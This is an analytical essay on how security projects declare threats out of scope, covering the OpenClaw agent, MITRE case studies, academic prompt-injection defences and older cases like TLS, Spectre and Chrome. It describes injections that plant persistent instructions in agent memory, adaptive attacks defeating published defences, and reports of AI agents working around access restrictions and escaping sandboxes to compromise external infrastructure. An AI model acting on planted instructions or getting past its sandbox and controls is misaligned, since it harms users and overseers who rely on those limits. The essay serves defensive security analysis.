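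The maintainers have since revised the list several times. An early version had five entries, including the ones on untrusted operators and local files. A later version had ten, and narrowed the prompt injection entry to attacks that involve only prompt injection. The original wording, read literally, excluded even an injection that broke out of a sandbox. The trust page still states "Nothing is out of scope," but the current version of OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* no longer does. It refers readers to SECURITY.md for which reports the project accepts, and still gives direct prompt injection and malicious skills the highest priority.

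Both positions can be true because the threat model covers the risks the designers try to reduce, while the scope for reports covers the specific defects they will accept from outsiders and repair. OpenClaw's designers already assume that clever wording can fool the model, so they learn very little from one more example, and there may be no code to change. A report that an injection escaped the sandbox gives them a specific defect to fix.

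The project also needed a quick way to turn reports down. Steinberger counts 1,309 security advisories on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April, about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 that GitHub listed as critical, they published only 14. Some of the rejected reports merely described the agent running commands or plugins executing code. Steinberger describes SECURITY.md as "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", and maintainers can cite it when they close a bad report.

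These numbers show that the project needed triage, but not that it excluded the right reports. An invalid report might describe an imaginary bug or a real attack that SECURITY.md excludes, and Steinberger does not distinguish between the two. Not all of the 535 published advisories describe flaws. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) reproduces one from 3 March in which the maintainers only declare an exclusion, by clarifying that OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code.

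If a threat is outside the report scope, owners who follow the advisories may hear nothing about it, even if the designers rank it highest, as with OpenSSL's exclusions. The threat also has no deadline for a fix. The trust page sets a target of seven days to fix a critical vulnerability, but the threat model sets no such target for its most urgent threats. It has listed a sandbox for skills under the highest priority since February.

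### MITRE's four cases

OpenClaw's threat model uses ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw covering four cases from the previous two weeks. All four came from security researchers rather than criminals.

In the first, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, got credentials for connected applications from a configuration file, and used the chat interface to gain full control of the container in which an agent was running. The maintainers treat public exposure as out of scope because they tell owners to avoid it. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. But OpenClaw's *Security* acknowledges that the project's container images accept outside connections by default,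 and tells owners to require a login. This default is understandable, since software in a container often has to accept outside connections to be reachable at all, but it means that fewer mistakes by an owner can expose the gateway. The count of hundreds dates from late January, when OpenClaw was growing quickly, so it doesn't show how many gateways are exposed now.

In the second case, researchers published a skill with a hidden malicious prompt on the marketplace, which was called ClawdHub at the time. The skill could run any code on a user's computer. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but MITRE links that figure to weaknesses in the marketplace's API that created a false sense of trust. The download count is therefore poor evidence of how many people installed the skill.

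The third case, which MITRE lists as CVE-2026-25253, was an ordinary vulnerability that crossed boundaries the maintainers do defend. If an owner clicked a malicious link, the attacker's page could connect to the gateway through the owner's browser. The page could then change the agent's settings, turn off confirmation, leave the sandbox and run commands on the computer. The attack also worked against a gateway running on the owner's machine, so keeping OpenClaw off the public internet was not enough to prevent it.

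The last case involves two exclusions. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put a prompt injection in a web page that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model ran a script that planted instructions for the agent to load in later sessions, which let the attacker keep sending it commands from a remote server. Under its current rules, OpenClaw would not accept a report of the injection alone if the owner had left the sandbox and approval prompts off. It would also not accept a report that depended on an attacker writing to the agent's trusted files.

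The maintainers exclude attacks on memory on the grounds that anyone who can edit memory files has "already crossed the trusted operator boundary". That is true of a person at the keyboard, but much less convincing for an agent that can write to its own files after reading a stranger's web page. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored material from web pages, the user and third-party skills in the same way, without recording how much to trust each source. The two exclusions are defensible separately, but together they leave out an attack that starts with a web page and lasts as long as the planted text stays in memory.

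### Criminal use and malicious skills

Criminals have targeted ClawHub, though there is less evidence of criminal use than of attacks shown in demonstrations. According to SecurityWeek, the ClawHavoc campaign spread malicious skills through the marketplace, and it is one of the known incidents covered by the checks in SecureClaw, a security tool for OpenClaw. By 4 February, ClawHub's filter also had a rule against one skill that the marketplace's developers labelled as known to be bad.

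MITRE rates the maturity of each technique in its investigation. It rates compromised software and the theft of data through an agent's tools as "realized", meaning that attackers have used them. It rates most of the others as "demonstrated". But these ratings include use "elsewhere in the wild", so they do not prove that attackers used each technique against OpenClaw.

The number of malicious skills is harder to establish. Steinberger reports that the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, but around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged. He does not say how many of the rest involved malware. The number of moderation issues is therefore a poor measure of the danger, though the appeals show that strict scanning burdens honest authors.

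### Flaws the project accepted and fixed

The maintainers did a lot of work within their declared scope. Steinberger lists fixes for problems including authentication bugs, sandbox escapes and mistakes in the approval process. Some of these fixes removed features that ordinary users had. Fort reports that by mid-February an autonomous AI system built by the security company AISLE had found 15 vulnerabilities, which AISLE also disclosed and helped fix. The project now checks proposed code against 148 rules derived from earlier reports and reviews, so that old bugs do not return.

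The maintainers accepted one report that they could plausibly have declined under their own rules. According to an advisory reproduced by GitLab, a bug in the browser tool let an authenticated user read any file on the gateway's computer. The maintainers rated it as high severity, even though SECURITY.md treats everyone who logs in as a trusted operator. They were probably right to accept it, since a tool that ignores its own file limits is defective whoever uses it. The case suggests that they apply the trust model with some judgement, which is good for users but makes it harder for researchers to predict which reports they will accept.

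### What ClawHub checks now

ClawHub has changed more than any other part of the project. In February its filter looked for suspicious words in a skill's name, description and file paths, but did not examine the code. According to the project's threat model, attackers could easily evade it. ClawHub now scans the code, has a language model review each skill for risky behaviour, and can send the skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. OpenClaw refuses to install a release from ClawHub if ClawHub has marked it as malicious and quarantined it. NVIDIA and Tencent have since contributed their own scanners, according to OpenClaw's blog.

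The current threat model lists the remaining gaps. New ways of disguising code can still get past the pattern checks, and the language-model and VirusTotal reviews work only if the marketplace's operators have enabled them. Most importantly, nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's privileges, so a skill that passes every check can still read whatever the agent can read, including its credentials. Better scanning makes an owner less likely to install a malicious skill, but does little to limit the damage once one is installed.

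The project also states the limits of its newer defences. It has released a library that stops plugins from accidentally writing outside their own folders, but a plugin with permission to run commands can still bypass it. It can also route the agent's network traffic through a proxy that can block forbidden destinations, but some kinds of traffic can avoid the proxy. Stating the limits alongside each defence is good practice because it lets owners see what other protection they need.

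### From one operator to a team

Changes in who uses OpenClaw are making the whole list harder to justify. In the spring, the documentation supported one user for each gateway and accepted a company-wide agent only when everyone using it belonged to the same trusted group. The current trust model supports "a single operator or a mutually trusting team" and gives team members named roles, which it describes as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation between users. By November, the project was promoting OpenClaw Multiplayer for shared work and OpenClaw Enterprise for managing agents in sensitive environments.

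By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of every other agent on the same gateway, including conversations with other users. The maintainers document this, explain how to restrict it, and close reports that treat it as a vulnerability. This access is convenient for one person with several agents, but in a small company, even one whose staff trust each other, a colleague could ask one agent to look up salaries that the office manager had discussed with another.

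## Research defences against prompt injection and their stated conditions

OpenClaw's maintainers tell owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and to rely on the controls around it. Researchers have proposed many such controls, along with ways to make the model harder to manipulate. Their papers usually have a section on the threat model, so their exclusions are easier to find than those of most products. A company that adopts one of these defences also relies on its stated conditions being met.

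### What three defences take for granted

AgentArmor, from ByteDance, turns the record of an agent's run into a graph of which prompts and data influenced each tool call, and checks the graph against security rules before the call goes ahead. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model is trusted and that tools behave as specified. The system offers no protection against a tool that misreports its output or a model with a backdoor. "Trusted" here presumably means only that nobody has tampered with the model. The assumption about tools is harder to meet, since a malicious skill installed from ClawHub violates it.

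*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to establish why an agent proposes a tool call. It reruns the agent on a version of the outside content with weaker instructions, and blocks the call if the agent no longer proposes it. The paper declares two kinds of attack out of scope. One changes only the text of an answer, for example by biasing an agent's review of a research paper. The other occurs when the user hands the whole decision to content that an attacker can edit, as in "complete the to-do list in this file".

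He and colleagues define the second exclusion carefully. Suppose a user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. An attack that only changes which of the two gets the email is out of scope, but one that makes the agent write to Carol is in scope. Some exclusion of this kind is unavoidable, because an attacker who can edit the to-do list doesn't need to trick the agent. AttriGuard excludes text-only attacks because it checks tool calls, and a misleading summary contains none. If an email made the office assistant misstate the price in a contract, AttriGuard would have nothing to block, and the employee might act on the wrong figure.

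APEX writes a contract from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and where each detail, such as a recipient's address, may come from. APEX checks every outgoing action against the contract. It also plants decoy values in what the agent reads and refuses any action that contains one. *APEX* (2026) assumes that the user's task, the tool registry and the defence itself can be trusted. Its scope excludes both effects that bypass the registered tools and any harm that the user's own request permits, such as a reply to an email thread in which the attacker has shaped only the content.

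The assumption that the user's task is trustworthy fails if the user pastes in an attacker's text, as the victim did in OX Security's attack on Windsurf. APEX also registers each tool once and reuses the registry entry, so if an update gave a connector new powers, its entry would presumably be wrong until somebody registered the connector again.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) surveys 78 papers on attacks and defences. Researchers generally assume that the developer's and the user's prompts are trustworthy, and most assume the same of the model's training data and the databases from which agents retrieve documents. The survey's main criticism is that defences and benchmarks largely overlook tasks in which the agent must decide what to do from what it reads. Many defences score well by suppressing what the agent reads, which would make them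 much less useful in practice. None of the eight defences the team tested combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay.

This criticism is closely related to the exclusions in AttriGuard and APEX. The more of an agent's work involves acting on what other people write, the more of it falls outside such defences. Such work includes answering mail, the office assistant's main job.

### Treating the model as untrusted

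*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, drops the condition that AgentArmor places on the model. It makes no assumption about how the model behaves, how well it resists manipulation or whether it has a backdoor. Security depends on the operating system, the sandbox, a written policy and a reference monitor, which permits or refuses each action under that policy. Most tools, like the model, are outside the trusted computing base. The model may attack the monitor, so the monitor has to withstand it as an operating system withstands a hostile program.

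This approach depends heavily on the policy being right. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what the user wanted, and that checking this is an open problem. In one of the eleven real attacks it analyses, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one that could do so as a side effect. Even if the monitor had enforced that policy perfectly, the data would still have leaked.

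The paper also objects to using a second model as the monitor, because nobody can state precisely what such a monitor will permit. That objection applies to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, but the classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did. A fixed rule is better if someone can write one that fits the task, but otherwise a fallible classifier may still be better than a tired human reviewer.

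### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks, and so tacitly assume that attackers will not study the defence and adapt to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection without that assumption. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In one comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attacks in none.

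Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. Their figures therefore don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

He et al. tested AttriGuard with a version of the same method. The attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time when the agent used Gemini 2.5, while the other defences in the test let through between 29.5% and 82.0%. AttriGuard had stopped every fixed attack, so the fixed tests had overstated its protection. They state that AttriGuard is not provably robust.

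The 12 defences that failed were "in-band", meaning they worked on the model or on the text it read. An out-of-band defence uses rules outside the model to decide which actions are allowed. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues pointed out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that researchers had tested these defences mainly on fixed attacks too. The team then tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of privilege rules.

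The study used AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for injection attacks on agents, with a small open model, and was run three times. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

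Surprisingly, an attack designed to beat Progent did worse than one that was not. Narisetty and colleagues think that trying to fool the defence probably made the injected instruction less persuasive to the agent, so the weakness of the attack may explain the low figure as much as Progent does. One of the three groups of tasks had no successful attacks even without Progent, which lowers all the averages. On the tasks that used Slack, Progent reduced the standard attack's success rate from 58.3% to 10.8%. The researchers are frank about these limits, though their company sells security tools built on the same principle.

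They did not test an attack that uses only actions the agent already has permission to take, and they call this the next study to do. APEX excludes a similar case, so there is little evidence about how these defences perform where their designers expect them to be weakest.

### A reference agent that never obeys strangers

A proof can cover untried attacks, but only if someone first defines what it should prove. The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's secrets. This is too strict for a useful agent. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times reveals part of the calendar to anyone who asks, as the user intended. Designers can list the permitted disclosures, but they need a new list for each task.

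*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) takes its definition of relative security from research on Spectre. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if all its leaks also occur in the reference agent.

In Dongol's model, a trusted planner reads the user's request and fixes the steps before the agent reads anything from outside. A monitor then allows or refuses each tool call and each read of untrusted content. The attacker writes the untrusted content and sees any permitted calls that reach them, such as an email to their address. The attacker also chooses which content the model wrongly treats as an instruction and when the model acts on it. A proof that holds for every such choice does not depend on how well the model was trained.

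For a run t of an agent, let Sec(t) be the secrets involved, Act(t) the content the attacker supplies, and Obs(t) what the attacker observes. Two runs t₁ and t₂ leak the pair of secrets (s₁, s₂) if

Sec(t₁) = s₁, Sec(t₂) = s₂, Act(t₁) = Act(t₂) and Obs(t₁) ≠ Obs(t₂).

The attacker supplied the same content both times but saw different results, so it can tell s₁ from s₂. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak (s₁, s₂), two runs of the reference agent starting from the same memory and trusted inputs also leak (s₁, s₂).

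The two reference runs must use the same attacker content, but it can differ from the content in the real runs. This is why the definition accepts the calendar assistant. Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. The stranger could have learned the same thing by sending a genuine meeting request. If the email also gets the assistant to send a private reset code, the assistant fails the definition, because no email would make the reference agent send that code.

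The definition considers one pair of secrets at a time, so it can accept more than a user would want. Suppose a task lets a stranger guess a secret and learn whether the guess is right, and an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. With the reference agent, the stranger can already distinguish any two secrets by guessing one of them, so the definition counts the full disclosure as secure. Dongol also gives a stricter definition that rejects this case by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen without regard to the secrets.

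### The summariser and the early fence

In Dongol's first example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, which this task doesn't require. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to request a page from the attacker's server, with the account number in the URL.

Two runs have the same email but different account numbers, s₁ and s₂. If the model follows the email's instructions, the attacker's server receives a different request in each run, so the runs leak (s₁, s₂). The reference agent never fetches anything, so the attacker sees nothing in any of its runs and there is no matching leak. The agent being tested is therefore not relatively secure.

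Dongol closes the leak with a fence, a rule in the monitor that withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the request, but the monitor blocks it, so the attacker sees nothing in either run.

Suppose an agent can send messages, and its plan includes a fence, a step that withdraws this ability. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then raises the fence, an injection in the email can send the secret out. If the agent raises the fence after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injection can still send whatever was already in the agent's memory, such as data from an earlier session. Only the plan that raises the fence before reading the email is secure for every choice the attacker makes about the model, provided that each injection makes a single call.

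### The fence theorem and its limits

The fence theorem generalises the repair to the summariser. Suppose that when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection can call. The agent is then relatively secure for every plan, whichever content the model follows and whenever it follows it. The proof relies on a refused call changing nothing the attacker can see, so the reference agent can wait while the real one makes refused calls, and the two then continue in step. The result also satisfies Dongol's stricter definition. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result.

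The theorem applies only if each injection makes a single call. An injection that runs a whole program could overwrite a value that the plan later sends, so the agent would need a sandbox as well. The model must also obey injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so its decision to obey can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's replies. A real agent that reacts to a refusal by trying something else would violate this condition.

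The attacker in the theorem sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between reads, so it can miss a leak in which a secret affects how many messages go out. It covers runs that end, and for an agent that runs in an endless loop, Dongol has to add the condition that the model cannot go on obeying injections forever.

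A fence also makes the agent less useful. If an assistant loses the ability to send mail once it reads an email, it can't reply to that email. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tool. Even a monitor that refused every call would satisfy relative security, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

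For agents that must reply, Dongol considers asking the user for approval. If the user approves the next use of the sending tool, an injection can use that approval to send the user's private data. If the user approves the exact message, only that message can go out. But an attacker who can observe when the reply arrives may still learn whether a secret equals the approved reply, because an injected attempt to send the secret succeeds early if the two match.

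Spotlighting, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, marks untrusted text and instructs the model not to obey it. Dongol uses the same method to prove that no marking can make the summariser secure if the attacker chooses how the model interprets the text. Spotlighting works only if the model ignores instructions in the marked text, which no proof about the marks can establish.

### Seven conditions for using the theorems

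Dongol lists seven assumptions that a running system must satisfy for the theorems to apply. The paper names most of the failures in the last column, and the others follow from the assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted program carries out the plan, so the model cannot skip or change a step | The model itself runs the plan |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and every read of untrusted content has to pass the monitor, which rules on them one by one | The agent uses a browser outside the monitor's control, or makes parallel calls that the monitor does not put in order |
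| Mediated reads | Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The software loads new mail into the model's context before the monitor acts |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | An error message, a public log or a rate limit reveals the refusal |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps or, in the fence theorem, their timing | Showing the user an answer loads an image from the attacker's server, or an eavesdropper times a streamed answer |
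| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content | A memory store carries that content into the new session |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted inputs | The agent trusts a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations |

AgentDojo's software satisfies complete mediation and mediated reads because it checks and executes every call itself. A product may not do this, so a defence that works well on the benchmark could stop protecting the product when a customer adds a browser. The office assistant would also break the last assumption if its makers treated the employee's calendar as trusted, since strangers can add to it by sending invitations.

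Dongol also excludes several problems from the whole framework, including side channels, injections that make the agent do harm without leaking anything, systems of several agents, planner errors, and tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool's description. The framework also does not cover tools whose replies depend on the call. For instance, an attacker who ran a search engine could read the user's data in a query and choose the reply based on that data.

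The exclusion of agents whose model chooses every call as it goes probably affects the most products. These agents have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe this loop, in which the model picks a tool, reads the result and picks another, as the standard design. Dongol's results are therefore most useful to a team that is still choosing an architecture and offer little to one that has already shipped a standard agent.

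### When the agent exceeds its task without an attacker

Most of this research looks for a third party's influence on the agent. In Dongol's framework, the model can depart from the plan only by obeying something it has read, so the framework cannot describe an agent that exceeds its task on its own initiative. AttriGuard would probably miss such an agent too, because weakening outside content will not make an action disappear if that content did not cause it. APEX is more likely to catch it, because its contract lists what the user permitted, which does not depend on what caused the action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies its requirements equally to manipulation, model errors and misaligned objectives.

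Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides evidence that agents do exceed their tasks. It describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have, such as working around access restrictions. All of these cases had minimal real-world impact.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a more serious incident at OpenAI, in which no outside attacker directed the agents. The agents were running in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, with some model-level safeguards switched off. The sandboxes restricted direct connections to the internet, but the agents used a shared service that supplied software packages to communicate with one another and make requests to the wider internet. They then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access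 to an OpenAI research cluster.

The paper argues that the escape happened because the sandbox didn't mediate every route out, and that it doesn't prove containment is hopeless. That is fair, but anyone can describe an escape that way afterwards. It is much harder to know beforehand that every route is mediated, and Dongol's theorems don't help with this because they assume complete mediation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes combining sandboxes during research with alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model. The makers of the office assistant declared messages that steer it into permitted actions out of scope, but wrote nothing about what it might do when no message steers it.

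## What the cases share and where they differ

The TLS specification stated its exclusions years before anyone published an attack, and AMD's designers did the same. Anthropic explained the limits of its trust prompt and of MCP after researchers had reported attacks on both. Chip makers had written down hardly any exclusions before Spectre.

| Exclusion | When declared | Ground given | What changed | Who used it | Time until a public attack | Owner's response |
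|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS: a small timing channel | Beforehand, 2006 | Signal too small to exploit | Better clocks and statistics; reuse in DTLS | Researchers | Seven years | Libraries patched; TLS 1.3 dropped the encryption mode |
| Spectre: traces of work the processor discards | Tacit | None written | Researchers combined known techniques | Researchers; criminal use hard to confirm | Decades | Chrome moved its boundary to the process |
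| AMD's trusted hardware: physical attacks on a running server's memory bus | Beforehand, 2020 | Needs local access and significant resources | Equipment fell to about $1,000 | Researchers | Under six years | AMD restated the exclusion |
| Cline's supply chain: a job open to strangers shared a cache with the release job | Tacit | None written | Cline added an agent that read public issues | An unidentified attacker, probably by this route | Eight weeks | Cline removed the agent and the shared cache |
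| Claude Code: whatever a trusted folder's configuration starts | In reply to reports, 2026 | The user consented | Strangers' branches arrived later; pipelines had no user | Researchers | Attack came first | Anthropic kept the rule and added detail to the prompt |
| MCP: launching any program an application names | In reply to a report, 2026 | Developers must check their input | Web services let strangers supply the command | Researchers; attackers too, through LiteLLM | Attack came first | Anthropic kept the design and reworded its guidance |
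| OpenClaw: prompt injection that bypasses no other control | Beforehand, January 2026 | The owner had allowed the action | The agent stored a stranger's text in its own memory | Researchers | Days | Maintainers revised the list several times |
| Research defences: attackers who adapt to the defence | Tacit | None written | Testers studied each defence before attacking it | Researchers | Varied | Some later papers test adaptive attacks |

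Only three of the eight exclusions were written down before the attack. That count depends on which exclusion is chosen to represent each case. For example, SLSA's designers also publish a list of what their scheme leaves out.

### Five grounds and what defeats them

Calling an attack infeasible is a prediction about other people's skill and budgets, and it fails once somebody carries out the attack at a tolerable cost, as happened to TLS and AMD. The prediction can at least be tested. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a single successful attack refutes an assumption about what attackers cannot do, whereas no observation can refute an assumption about what they can do. An owner can still avoid the test by changing the reason for the exclusion. After the price of the equipment collapsed, AMD kept its exclusion but stopped mentioning resources.

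Designers also exclude whatever happens below the level at which they describe their system. This is safe only while the lower level doesn't reveal what the upper one is supposed to hide. That assumption failed even for seL4, an operating-system kernel built far more carefully than a browser. According to Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, seL4's 8,700 lines of code came with 200,000 lines of proof, part of which showed that the kernel keeps data confidential. Spectre broke that guarantee through small timing differences that nobody had thought to rule out. Böhme adds that banning the known leaks would not restore the guarantee, because the developers would have to define and exclude every optimisation that depends on a secret, including those that chip makers have yet to invent.

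Designers often declare a threat out of scope because somebody else is responsible for it, and often that is correct. In *What are we trying to protect* (2019), a discussion on an IETF mailing list, Eric Rescorla wrote that a proposed problem statement suited computer security in general but not the IETF, and used Spectre as the example. The reason fails if the other party has not accepted responsibility, as with the side channels that AMD and OpenSSL each leave to someone else. TLS 1.3 leaves the size and timing of messages to application developers, who evidently can affect the leak. McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers scored 98.0% against GPT-4.1 mini on OpenAI's service and 89.7% against the same model on Microsoft's, before either company added padding. The protocol was also the same, so the difference presumably came from how each company ran its service.

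Consent is a good reason to declare a risk out of scope if the user knew what they were agreeing to and it stays the same. That reason fails when a stranger's branch arrives months later, and fails completely in a pipeline with no user. Chromium's developers hold their own prompts to a stricter standard than the makers of coding agents do. They want to hear about any prompt that a user could accept by accident, such as one whose default would be accepted by somebody holding down the Enter key. The four coding agents that Utevsky compared all preselected the option to trust the folder. That default favours the riskier answer, although pressing Enter once on purpose is not an accident.

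The last reason for declaring an attack out of scope is that an attacker with that much access has already won. This holds only if the attacker gained the access by some other means and the access is effectively total. It fails for OpenClaw's memory files, because a stranger can use a web page to get the agent to edit them.

*Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (2022) suggests a less respectable reason for some exclusions. Too often, it argues, researchers treat as realistic only those threat models under which they can prove security or stop the attacks by technical means. The paper's alternative is to prove a statement of the form

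A ⟹ B ∨ P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ,

meaning that whenever A holds, either the desired property B holds or one of the listed attacks P₁ to Pₙ has taken place. An operator can then ask whether each attack is possible in their own setting. That is easier than checking that a general description of the attacker has missed nothing.

### What changed around the exclusions

The exclusions in TLS and in AMD's hardware failed because measurement became easier. In most of the other cases, the attackers needed no new ability because the defenders or their customers had changed something.

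One such change occurs when an old design is used in a new setting. For example, DTLS reused advice written for TLS, and some web services let visitors supply the commands that MCP's launch mechanism runs.

A new component can also rely on an old guarantee, as AgenticOS relies on the isolation of AMD's and Intel's chips. The people who add the component may never have read the conditions attached to the guarantee, and those who wrote them may not know the component exists.

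Automation that removes a person has the same effect on exclusions based on consent. Cline's agent read issues that a maintainer would once have read, and a maintainer would presumably not have followed an instruction in an issue's title to run a command. Even where a person must still approve actions, approval fatigue makes that check weaker.

Spectre fits none of these patterns well, because the belief that discarded work reveals nothing was already false when chip designers adopted it. The assumptions behind the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were also false from the start, and the main change was a harder test. Watching for changes in the world would not have exposed such assumptions, so somebody had to try the attack.

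### How the owners responded

Chrome's engineers redrew the boundary, which took substantial resources but also let them undo the damage from an earlier patch, something a new patch rarely allows. Google (2018) planned to restore the precise timers it had removed from desktop Chrome, because a page running a Spectre attack could now steal much less of value.

Fixing one instance is quicker, and it is enough if that instance is the whole problem. Otherwise more fixes are needed, as happened in the TLS libraries after Lucky Thirteen and with the git commands that Claude Code ran before its trust prompt.

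Rewording the documentation, as Anthropic did for MCP, protects nobody directly, but it can commit an owner to work that hasn't started yet. Chromium's developers had left fingerprinting, in which websites recognise a browser by its characteristics, out of their threat model. In August 2019 they said they would treat it as a privacy bug and try to resolve it, though they acknowledged that their goals were long-term.

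Some owners add protections in areas they have declared out of scope, without promising anything about those areas. AMD did this for one physical attack, and Anthropic did it for some credentials in trusted folders. Chrome has gone furthest, for an exclusion that people have criticized for years.

### Chrome and the attacker who is already inside

Chromium treats attacks by anyone who can run software as the user as out of scope, which covers malware as well as a person at the keyboard. Criminals exploit this gap on a large scale with infostealers, tools that collect saved passwords and the cookies that keep a person logged in to a website. The right cookie may let a thief into an account without the password.

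Island's *The Chromium Security Paradox* (2025) makes the critics' case. In 2008, a user told Chromium that a widely available tool could extract Chrome's saved passwords. Island's researcher searched eight years of bug reports and found more than 400 with replies that linked to this exclusion. Chromium had marked fewer than 30 of them as fixed. Island sells a rival browser, and the count includes duplicates and false positives. A project would also be expected to fix few of the reports it considers out of scope. Infostealer infections are better evidence. Island, citing Kaspersky, says infostealers infected more than ten million devices in 2023. Even Island thinks it unfair to expect a consumer browser to stop every kind of attack.

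Google eventually built defences there anyway. On Windows, any program running as the user could ask the operating system to decrypt Chrome's cookies. Google (2024) announced a service with system privileges that records which application encrypted the data and refuses decryption requests from any other application. Malware then has to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome, and antivirus software is more likely to notice either. Google promised that the service would make attacks harder, but admitted that malware with high enough privileges could still get past it. Elastic Security Labs' *Katz and Mouse Game* reports that many infostealers had new code to bypass the service within months, as Chrome's security team had predicted.

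The next attempt was designed on the assumption that the theft would succeed. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) says that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from taking cookies on any operating system. In the scheme it describes, a security chip in the computer holds a private key that cannot leave the chip. Chrome has to prove that it has access to the key before a website issues a new short-lived cookie, so a cookie copied to another machine soon expires. The paper reports a "significant reduction" in session theft where Google used an early version, but gives no figure. The scheme only helps on websites that adopt it, and malware that stays on the victim's computer can presumably still use the session from there.

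The reason for the exclusion has held up well, and Google's engineers were still giving much the same reason in 2026. But Chromium claimed only that nothing Chrome does could provide a serious guarantee, which left room for defences that make theft harder without guaranteeing protection. Critics are right that Google was slow to add such defences on Windows, though they would be wrong to demand a guarantee.

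Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* makes the same exclusion for Edge, but calls the part about stored passwords provisional, to last "until more defensible mitigations are put in place". It also describes a report that looked like a local attack but had some merit. Edge briefly kept an installer in the Downloads folder, where a website could have placed a malicious file under a name that the installer would load. The attack required a download but didn't require control of the computer. A reviewer who sent a standard reply linking to the exclusion, without reading the report closely, would have missed that difference.

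### Why many excluded attacks never come

These cases cannot show how often exclusions fail, because each involves one that did. Estimating a failure rate would require tracking every exclusion in force on some past date, including the uneventful ones. One exclusion that seems likely to last is Chromium's rule that a crash is not a security bug if the program was using memory very near address zero. The rule relies on every supported system blocking at least the first 32 kilobytes of memory, which anyone can check. If the address could be further from zero, the crash does count as a security bug.

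Many attacks that would work never happen because they do not pay. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* sets out the arithmetic for criminals who want money. The average gain from an attack, counting failures, must exceed its average cost. Attacks that need effort for each victim also require a way to pick victims. If a fraction d of people are worth attacking, and a fraction T of attacks must pay off, the criminal needs a visible sign about T/d times as common among good targets as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must pay off, the sign has to be 500 times as common. Few signs are that good, so most people who could be robbed are left alone. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses similar reasoning to explain why most internet users appear unharmed each year despite their weak defences.

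The article lists physical side channels among attacks that don't scale, because getting close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one. That supports the old TLS exclusion for people browsing at home. AWS adds that open Wi-Fi, the easiest kind of network to intercept, is too slow and unstable for Lucky Thirteen's measurements. The scaling argument helps AMD less, because an attacker who steals a key from one server can spread the cost over many targets.

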